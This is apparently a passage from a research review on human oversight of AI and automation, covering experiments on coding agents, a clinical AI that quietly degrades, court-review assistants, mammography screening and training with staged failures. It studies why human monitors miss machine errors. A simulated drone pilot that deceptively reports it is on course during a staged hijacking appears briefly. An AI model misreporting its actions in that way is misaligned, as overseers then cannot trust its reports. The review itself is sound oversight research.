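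People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this does not prove that slower checking works better. Those who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, so an employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes might underrate the best ones. Eye movements, which had been informative in the autopilot experiment, were not a reliable sign of good checking here.

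The results partly match the older pattern. People missed faults that nothing drew to their attention, and a single good result may have made them less watchful. But no group wrote the programs unaided, so we can't tell whether supervising an agent made anyone worse at spotting defects. The agent also got four out of six programs wrong, which makes it a poor stand-in for a machine that almost never fails.

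A supervisor who misses many errors can still be useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with human involvement than alone.

Experiments on remote supervision often study something other than how well people monitor. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) had 23 people help automated vehicles past road works, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. It compared three ways of giving instructions, such as planning the vehicle's path or setting points for it to pass through. Because the vehicles requested help, the experiment does not test whether a supervisor would notice one that failed silently. The *FleetScape* study of drone pilots came closer to testing this, because pilots with more than about ten drones mostly waited for alerts.

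### What a short session leaves out

The 1993 flight simulation gave researchers 40 × 4 × 0.5 = 80 hours of monitoring. If a real autopilot failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, they would need 125 experiments of that size to see one failure on average. Experimenters therefore make faults common, and participants soon learn to expect them. A pilot who has not seen a fault for three years has learned not to expect one, so detection rates in the laboratory are probably higher than hers would be.

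On the other hand, students lose nothing if they miss a fault in a simulation. Professionals might watch more carefully because they fear a crash or losing their jobs, so results from students could also be too pessimistic. Researchers cannot ethically test this by letting real aircraft fail.

The sessions are also short. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that air traffic controllers regularly work shifts of more than six hours and must cope with fatigue and disrupted sleep as well as monotony. A ninety-minute session with an autopilot can show how people respond after waiting a minute and a half, but not how months of uneventful shifts affect their habits or skills.

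### What effective oversight needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that treats the person monitoring an AI system as part of a wider organisation. The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks. It calls oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

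They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as in the navigation experiment. In error detection, the person notices inadequate output and decides whether to override it, as with the coding agent. In "synergy", the person corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together outperform either alone. The order is debatable, because someone who takes over from a system that fails without warning must first detect the failure.

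Gaube and colleagues group the conditions for successful oversight into human, technical and organisational factors. The overseer needs knowledge, skill and motivation, a reasonably reliable system with a display that helps her see risks, and an employer who gives her time, resources and clear responsibilities. The experiments support several items on this list, such as programming skill for people who check code. But a hospital can't use the list to work out how much time is enough, or whether a better display can make up for a doctor's tiredness.

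The framework also spreads oversight across at least three layers. If software checks brain scans for bleeding, for example, a radiologist might correct a report on one patient, while a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients and retrains the software. A compliance officer could use patients' reports to insist on that retraining. Most of the experiments here tested people in the radiologist's position, who had seconds or minutes to notice a fault. The developer's detection rate could be quite different, because she has weeks of records and can look for patterns that no single scan would reveal.

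## Experiments on people who approve or decide with machine advice

An approver has to judge whether the machine's answer is right. Researchers have tested this in more than a hundred experiments. In nearly all of them, a machine gives an answer, such as "fake review" or "genuine review", and a person makes the final choice.

To test whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone (complementarity), researchers need three scores: the person's, the machine's, and the pair's. Many studies compare the pair only with the unaided person, which shows whether the advice helps the person but not whether the person adds anything to the machine.

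### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that reported all three scores. Because some experiments measured accuracy and others errors or quality, they converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

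The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. Hedges' g also includes a small correction for bias. The researchers averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Their model allowed the true effect to differ between experiments and accounted for cases where several results came from the same experiment.

People working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = +0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, the pair would score 6.4 points above the unaided person and 2.3 points below the better of the two, so an employer who cared only about the score would have done better on average to let the better one work alone.

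The results varied enormously, though, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to something other than sampling error. Some conditions turned the loss into a gain:

| Results included | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 |

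The gain for creative work is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss for choices. Showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer are both popular ways to help them, but neither made a significant difference on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which people do better with AI than without it, so the +0.64 estimate may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

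A hospital could still have good reason to keep a doctor in the loop even if she lowers overall accuracy. Patients may be better off if she prevents a few disastrous mistakes and makes a larger number of trivial ones. Most of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike.

### How a pair can do worse than its better member

In an invented example, benefits software gets 90 of every 100 claims right and a clerk working alone gets 80 right. When the clerk sees the software's answer before she pays or refuses each claim, she rejects 10% of its right answers and accepts 60% of its wrong ones.

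The clerk changes 9 of the machine's 90 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 4 of its 10 wrong answers, so together they get 81 + 4 = 85 claims right. The clerk does better with the advice than without it, but the office would get 90 right by using the machine alone.

Let p be the share of the software's answers that are right, r the share of right answers she rejects, and c the share of wrong answers she rejects. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, then

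accuracy of the pair = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

The clerk and the software together are more accurate than the software alone only if (1 − p)c is greater than pr, where p is the probability that the software is right, c is the probability that the clerk rejects a wrong answer, and r is the probability that she rejects a right one. She must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when the software is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is right 99% of the time.

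| | Software right on 90, clerk catches 40% of its mistakes | Software right on 70, clerk catches 40% | Software right on 70, clerk catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers she keeps | 81 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Total right, out of 100 | 85 | 75 | 84 |
| Better of the two alone | 90 (software) | 80 (clerk) | 80 (clerk) |

In the middle column, the clerk would have done better to ignore the software. The last column is the only one where she is good enough at spotting its mistakes for the two together to do better than either alone.

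Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% for people alone, 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the two together. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The hypothesis is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

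Skilled professionals don't always make better decisions with machine advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, although extra contextual information did help them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information. Unless radiologists can correct these errors, Agarwal and colleagues think most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

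### Which AI systems the average covers

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. In about 85% of the results, people chose between fixed options, as with the hotel reviews. OpenAI released GPT-4 only in March 2023, so the average must mostly reflect older, narrower programs and is weak evidence about an office that uses a current chatbot to draft letters.

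Experiments with newer systems have often found the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning, including a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied where such gains might come from. They collected 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the ability to detect deception. More than 420 people recruited through a website and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them.

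Excluding one group of questions that were too easy for the model, the model got 68.9% right and the majority vote of the human participants got 49.9% right. The model was wrong and the majority vote right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even someone who always knew which to believe could add no more than 8.9 points to the model's score. The best automatic rule for choosing between them added 0.4 points, and the study was much too small to distinguish that from zero. The rule relied on the model's confidence, which was similar whether its answer was right or wrong.

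The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. But the gain depended on whether the model was right:

- Where the model was right, people improved by 17.4 percentage points.
- Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

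People gained mostly by adopting right answers, but an overseer's job is to catch wrong ones. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and neglect the second, even when the second was right. Still, the test used only 122 questions, too few to conclude that people gained nothing where the model was wrong. The participants also weren't specialists, and a chemist might have caught chemistry mistakes that they missed.

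### Why experience may not help

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts use advice better than novices, as one might expect if they know when it is wrong. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a recruitment website. They read tutors' comments to students after a maths problem and judged whether each was effective praise. The study counted specific comments on the student's effort as good praise and "Good job" as poor praise.

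Participants judged 20 comments in each version of the task. The researchers arranged for the AI's verdict to be right on 16 of them. In the simplest version with AI, participants saw only the verdict.

| | Trained tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70% | 74% |
| Wrong judgments where the AI was wrong | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong judgments on such comments without AI | 52% | 54% |

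The last row matters because people would have got many of these comments wrong even without bad advice. Bad advice raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for novices, so novices were more easily misled.

But the novices also gained more from good advice. We calculate from these figures that tutors rejected about 21% of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with 13% for novices. Since correct verdicts were four times as common as wrong ones, the novices were more accurate overall. Neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

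The result doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at using advice. The tutors, who were 22 years old on average, had tutoring experience but were no more accurate than the novices without AI, so they had little reason to overrule the AI more often. The skilled programmers who supervised a coding agent in an earlier experiment were better at their task than beginners, and they fixed far more of the hidden defects in its code. An employer choosing an approver should therefore test how well she does the task, and not rely on her years in the job.

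Explanations did not solve the problem. When the AI's verdict came with written reasons, participants followed wrong verdicts more often and took over 70% longer, without becoming significantly more accurate. (Whether training can teach people when to overrule an AI is a matter for other experiments.)

### Judging before seeing the advice

If a machine's answer sways people, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It ensures that people have, at least for a moment, a judgment of their own to compare with the advice.

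*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

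Only 12.5% of them, or six physicians, volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

By the end, every answer from the AI was wrong, so a physician who always accepted its answer would have scored zero. The physicians must have rejected more than half of its answers, yet most of them did not report that it had deteriorated. Apparently a doctor can correct a machine many times without concluding that it has broken. This matters if the hospital relies on doctors to report faults as well as to diagnose their own patients correctly.

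In the final block, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, while those who saw the answer first scored 65%. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians, so some of the gap may be due to chance. But the result does not support hospitals relying on having physicians judge first.

The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the final block. This may have made the cases harder, which would explain part of the decline. The experiment tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do. A more gradual failure might be even harder to notice, although doctors would have more time to compare their experiences.

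Giving a first answer can also make people stubborn. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI systems. For some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and chose a final answer. The teams did better than the players or the AI systems alone.

When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other was right, the players missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. They took the agreement as confirmation. Something similar could have happened to physicians whose wrong first answer matched the AI's, though this is speculation. The players were more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question.

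Every team in the quiz answered first, so the games can't show whether answering first helped. The organisers had also chosen questions that were hard for both people and machines, but where the strengths of one could make up for the weaknesses of the other. This gave the teams a better chance of complementarity than a typical office has.

### Checking court cases with quoted evidence

In most experiments so far, the machine and the person both did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed a small average gain, which could have been due to chance. Two larger recent studies suggest that dividing the work more carefully is worthwhile.

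The first experiment concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond to a claim. In debt collection cases in Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond. Court staff spend about four minutes on each claim, checking whether it meets more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, and that in 10% the court should have awarded less money.

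They built an assistant that searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, for evidence on each requirement. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the supporting passages. The reviewer can check these passages on the original pages and decide for herself.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of the requirements, compared with about 88% for students without it, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They also caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, while students without it caught 11 of 18.

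This division of work suits the task because checking a quoted payment date is quicker than finding it in 55 pages. For requirements that took a lot of searching, such as the last payment date, the students with the assistant made at most about half as many errors.

Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound claims, rather than from catching more bad ones. Unaided students often rejected sound claims, and the assistant made this less common. For the most serious defects, aided students rejected 9 of 11 bad cases and unaided students rejected 8 of 11.

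The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the assistant alone was right on about 93% of the requirements. That was only a percentage point below the students who used it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistant helps reviewers, but weak evidence that reviewers with the assistant do better than the assistant alone.

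The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, neither of which court staff normally have. But staff have reviewed hundreds of cases, and the students had reviewed almost none. Worledge and colleagues treat the results as a reason to run a more realistic test in the court.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different arrangement on a much larger scale. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the trial, AI software first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

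A person still read every image. The software changed how many people read each one, so radiologists spent more of their time on the women most likely to have cancer.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But a programme could find more cancers by picking up harmless ones and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a woman has had a clear screening and before her next one is due, or within two years of her last scheduled screening.

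Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published these results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

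The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than usual, so the result met their criterion. The trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%. The increase in the share of cancers detected was statistically significant.

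This is the strongest evidence here that a person and a machine can do well together, because it comes from a large randomised trial with real patients. It doesn't establish complementarity, since no group had its images read by the software alone. Sánchez also notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

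In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the image went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. It keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the AI but, unlike MASAI's method, doesn't save them a second reading.

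### Sending only some cases to people

A system can also decide most cases alone and send the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by checking whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%.

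On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, though, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When the researchers gave those sentences, about 15% of the total, to people and left the rest to the AI, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points to 89.3%.

The raters did better still when the AI showed them only search results and quoted evidence, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The court assistant did show its verdict, and the students still caught most of its mistakes, so hiding the verdict may not always be necessary.

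The method works only if the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes reasonably well. It did for these sentences, but not for the questions Xu and colleagues used, which is probably one reason they gained only 0.4 points. On their questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Breaking a question into parts can fail too. Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into smaller tasks and send the ones it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model might produce tasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

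If a welfare office sends its clerk only the claims on which the AI has low confidence, no one sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The office would need to check a random sample of the other claims as well.

The best division of work can also change as people learn. Jain and colleagues found that once raters improved with practice, even the quoted evidence no longer helped them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

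## Experiments on training people to work with machine partners

The raters who checked Gemini's sentences got better through practice alone. An employer would rather train people deliberately. The AI Act requires the overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training but does not specify what they should learn.

Training can have four different aims:

| Aim | What a benefits clerk might learn | How a researcher could test it |
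|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | To decide a claim from the file | Have her decide claims without the software |
| Knowing the machine's limits | That the software misreads handwritten forms | Ask her to predict which claims it will get wrong |
| Coordinating with the machine | To scan a missing payslip before the software runs, not afterwards | Measure how quickly she and the software finish a batch |
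| Catching the machine's errors | To compare the income figure with the payslip before approving | Plant wrong decisions and count how many she rejects |

Catching errors is the most important skill for a supervisor. The other skills help, since a clerk who cannot decide a claim herself will struggle to spot a wrong decision. But a clerk may know that the software misreads handwriting and still approve a handwritten claim without looking. Most of the experiments measured how well people worked with a machine that was functioning normally, and only a few deliberately made the machine fail to test whether people noticed.

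### Three ways to train a team

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes three methods that have worked consistently well for teams of people. A drone crew with a pilot, a navigator and a photographer could use any of them.

In procedural training, the crew rehearses the same standard steps until they become routine. This suits stressful work in which departing from the procedure could be disastrous. In cross-training, each member learns the others' duties. The navigator might spend a session at the photographer's desk and learn how early the photographer needs the aircraft's altitude. In perturbation training, the instructor disrupts the task so that the crew has to coordinate in a new way. For example, the instructor might cut the link between the photographer and the pilot, so that the navigator has to relay their messages. In direct comparisons, perturbation training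 has sometimes done better than cross-training.

The National Academies said it was still an open question whether any of these methods would suit teams that include an AI. A person would have to learn her own role, what the AI does, and how to interact with both the AI and her human colleagues, which might be too much at once. The report also recommended practising with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that people could cope when the AI failed.

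Each method relies on something that a machine may not provide. Procedural training works best with a partner that responds the same way every time, which an autopilot mostly does but a chatbot may not. Cross-training assumes that partners can swap places. A navigator can try the photographer's job, but she can't take the place of a machine that compares a million photographs in a minute.

### Swapping roles with a robot

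Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah, then both at MIT, found a way for a person to swap roles with a robot. In their task, the person placed screws and a robot arm drilled them. During cross-training, which took place in a virtual version of the task, the person sometimes did the drilling while the robot placed the screws. The robot learned how the person wanted the drilling done from how they did it themselves. People in the comparison group kept their own role and taught the robot by rating its actions.

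The 36 participants then did the job with a real robot. Those who had cross-trained spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot and 41% less time idle.

The method trained both partners at once, so the experiment can't separate what the people learned from what the robot learned. The study also didn't test oversight, such as whether someone who coordinated smoothly with the robot would notice it drilling in the wrong place. She might be less likely to notice if she had stopped watching it.

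### Better communication or a warning about faults

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared training in coordination with training about the machine's limits. Thirty teams operated a simulated drone that photographed targets on the ground. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed that their pilot was a computer program with limited language skills. The pilot was a researcher in another room following a script, so the experimenters could control exactly when the simulated program failed.

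Every team saw half an hour of slides and flew a 40-minute practice mission. There were three versions, with ten teams in each:

- The control version covered the basics of the task and of working as a team.
- In the coordination version, the pilot set a good example. If a teammate had not supplied some essential information, it asked after 20 seconds instead of 60, and it passed on its own information sooner.
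- In the calibration version, the slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it answered late, and a researcher told participants to send the message again.

The teams then flew five missions in which the equipment or the pilot sometimes failed. In an equipment failure, the photographer's screen might lose its flight data, for example, so that someone else had to read the figures out. When the pilot failed, it misunderstood messages or flew at the wrong altitude, and in a simulated hijacking it headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

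Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams did, and photographed targets more efficiently. They were no better at handling equipment failures, where the researchers had expected the training to help.

Johnson and colleagues also scored each team's communication by dividing the number of messages that offered information by the number that asked for it. A team that sent 30 updates and asked 20 questions would score 1.5. The coordination teams scored higher than both of the other groups, which suggests that their members were better at anticipating what their teammates needed.

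Teams that had heard about the pilot's faults performed no better than the control group. After the last mission, they reported more trust in the pilot than the other teams did, although a longer questionnaire showed no such difference. The warning seems to have made the failures less disappointing without helping people deal with them.

It isn't obvious why better communication helped with a pilot that misunderstood messages. Perhaps people who exchange figures early have more time to notice that one is wrong. The researchers had predicted a different result, and each version had only ten teams, so someone should repeat the experiment before an air force redesigns its courses.

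### Reading about a partner or practising with it

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared a manual with practice as ways to introduce people to an AI teammate. Sixty people from a university played a game in which they flew one aircraft and a simple AI flew another. Together they had to identify targets and then, at greater risk, the weapons at each target. Enemy fire did less damage to the AI's aircraft, so it made sense to give the AI more of the dangerous work.

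Twenty people read a six-page description of how the AI chose its route and what it was good at. Another twenty had a practice round with it. The remaining twenty learned only how to give it commands. All sixty then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| | Basic instructions | Manual | Practice round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 236 | 140 | 253 |
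| Right answers, out of 3, about what the AI would do | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both trained groups were quicker to send the AI after the weapons, but the third group had begun to do so by the later rounds. With this simple partner, training saved people a few minutes of working out how to use it.

People trained with the manual tended to leave all the dangerous work to the AI. This protected their own aircraft, but they usually missed the bonus for finishing early. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Most people found the formulas for the AI's priorities too complicated to be useful during the game. People who had practised with the AI were more willing to let it choose its own priorities, because they had already tried this when nothing was at stake. They also reported more effort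 and frustration.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a manual with structured practice and time to experiment. That seems sensible, but they did not test the combination. The AI never malfunctioned, so the study does not show whether people would catch its mistakes.

### Using a partner more without doing better

People can learn to use a machine more often without getting better at the job. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) had eight volunteers design railway networks in virtual reality with an AI agent that carried out spoken requests. Four practised however they liked, while an experimenter guided the other four, first telling them when to ask the agent for particular actions and then having them use it every 30 seconds.

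In the test sessions that followed, all four people who had guided practice kept using the agent, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the others used it at all. Yet the guided group did not deliver more passengers. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who practise alone may learn more about designing railways and less about using the agent. They then gave guided practice to five more people, all of whom also used the agent, but this second study had no comparison group.

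With four people in each group, one unusually good player could hide a real difference in performance. In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with guided practice on a logistics task "tended to achieve higher scores" than people who had directed their own learning. The agent helped most when the stakes in the game were highest, so it mattered when people used it as well as how often.

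Practice with software might also replace practice with colleagues who are busy. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024) tested training in which autonomous partners help people learn a cooperative task. The type of training had no significant effect on how well people did in the final evaluation.

For a supervisor, heavier use of the software is a poor measure of whether training succeeded. A course that doubles how often a clerk accepts the software's advice has helped only if the advice is usually right and she still rejects it when it is wrong.

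### Letting people see the machine fail

The most direct way to teach people to catch errors is to show them some. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried this in a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft. Automatic controls kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something broke, a computer assistant raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had two other tasks to do at the same time.

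*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment that used missed alarms. It involved 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following instructions. The students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they trained with a diagnostic assistant, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the assistant worked perfectly during training. For the rest, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers made sure these students knew about the misses.

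Everyone then supervised the spacecraft for 100 minutes. The assistant handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Warned about failures | Warned, and saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the assistant missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

The warning did little good until people had experienced a failure. But the warned group apparently needed only one missed alarm during the main session to learn what the others had learned in training. People may learn just as well on the job in an office where one mistake is tolerable, but on a real spacecraft the first missed alarm might kill the crew.

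At the end of the session, the assistant raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, and those who had seen missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. That training had taught them to watch for faults when there was no alarm, but not to question the assistant's diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by the group had found the same thing the other way round. Students who saw the assistant make wrong diagnoses in training checked its later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not look at the gauges more often when it reported nothing. The students evidently treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions that could differ in reliability. This is reasonable, but it means that trainers have to demonstrate a failure of every important function.

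In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the same idea with 88 students. This time the assistant carried out its repair as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, so the student was in the loop. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. All of them received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

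The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure reduced people's trust, which recovered slowly over the next two hours but never matched that of people who had seen no failure. People who saw the failure also checked slightly more of the relevant readings, 97% against 92%, without taking measurably longer.

However, five of the eleven people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to recognize the error. Most of them appear not to have taken in what they saw. An employer who monitored only whether staff opened the right screens would have rated them as careful.

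*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review co-authored by Manzey, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts suffer from both. These results seem to conflict with the review, but the two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". In these experiments, showing people failures made errors rarer but did not eliminate them, and merely telling people to check had little effect.

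The method can lead trainees to expect too many misses. In the first experiment, the assistant missed a fifth of the faults during training. If a real assistant misses one in ten thousand, trainees will either check far more than is worthwhile or learn over time that misses are rarer than the course suggested. An office could address this by continuing to plant a few wrong claims among the real ones, which might train clerks as well as test them.

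### Lessons on when to rely on advice

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) offers a method for choosing which failures to show when a trainer can't show them all. Before using the AI for real tasks, a person makes decisions on a small set of teaching examples and gets feedback on each.

The method assumes that the person being trained starts with a general habit, such as trusting the AI on everything. When she meets a new case, she compares it with the lessons she remembers. If it closely resembles one of them, she does what that lesson taught her, and otherwise she follows her habit. An algorithm picks the examples one at a time, each time adding the one that would most improve her decisions about when to rely on the AI.

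Suppose a clerk trusts the software on every claim, but it is wrong about most students' claims and a handful of other claims. A typical student's claim would make a good first lesson, because it would correct her misplaced trust on many later claims. A second student's claim would add little, so the next lesson should use a different kind of claim.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) added a written rule to each lesson and tested the result on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in pictures taken from cars. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, and people with the AI but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time. Lessons improved accuracy by about 5%, and people who had taken them relied on the AI 9% more.

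The second task used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people on these questions. People with the AI scored around 75%, slightly more than the AI alone, and the lessons made no difference.

One possible explanation is that people had more to learn with the traffic lights. Knowing which partner to believe in a given case helps a great deal when the two are equally good overall but make different mistakes. It helps less when the AI is much better almost everywhere, because "trust the AI" is then already a decent rule. Overseers may often be in this second position, with a machine that is usually better than they are and wrong in ways that are hard to describe in a lesson.

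### Whether training lasts and carries over

A course is more useful if people remember it months later (retention), if it helps them with a different task or machine (transfer), and if it prepares them for kinds of failure that it did not include. Few of the experiments tested for any of these effects.

| Experiment | When the test took place | A different task or machine? | A kind of failure not practised? |
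|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and Shah | Soon after training | Yes, from a virtual robot to a real one | No |
| Johnson and colleagues | The same day | No | Yes; coordination training helped with the pilot's failures but not with equipment |
| Bowers and colleagues | Right after training | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Right after training | No | No |
| Bahner and colleagues | The same day | No | Yes; seeing missed alarms did not help with a wrong diagnosis |
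| Reichenbach and colleagues | Up to two hours after the first failure | No | No |

None of these studies retested people a month later, though a nuclear operator might wait years between the course and the fault it was meant to prepare her for. In the spacecraft experiments, people's trust began to recover within two hours, so they might have gone back to checking less within a month, but that is a guess.

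Two of the experiments included unfamiliar failures. In one, practice with missed alarms helped only with more missed alarms. In the other, coordination training taught a more general habit, asking for information early, and it helped with failures that nobody had rehearsed. This suggests that a course should teach some general habits as well as a list of known faults, although two small experiments are limited evidence.

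General teamwork skills would be especially valuable to someone who works with several AI agents or often switches agents. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can learn these skills efficiently.

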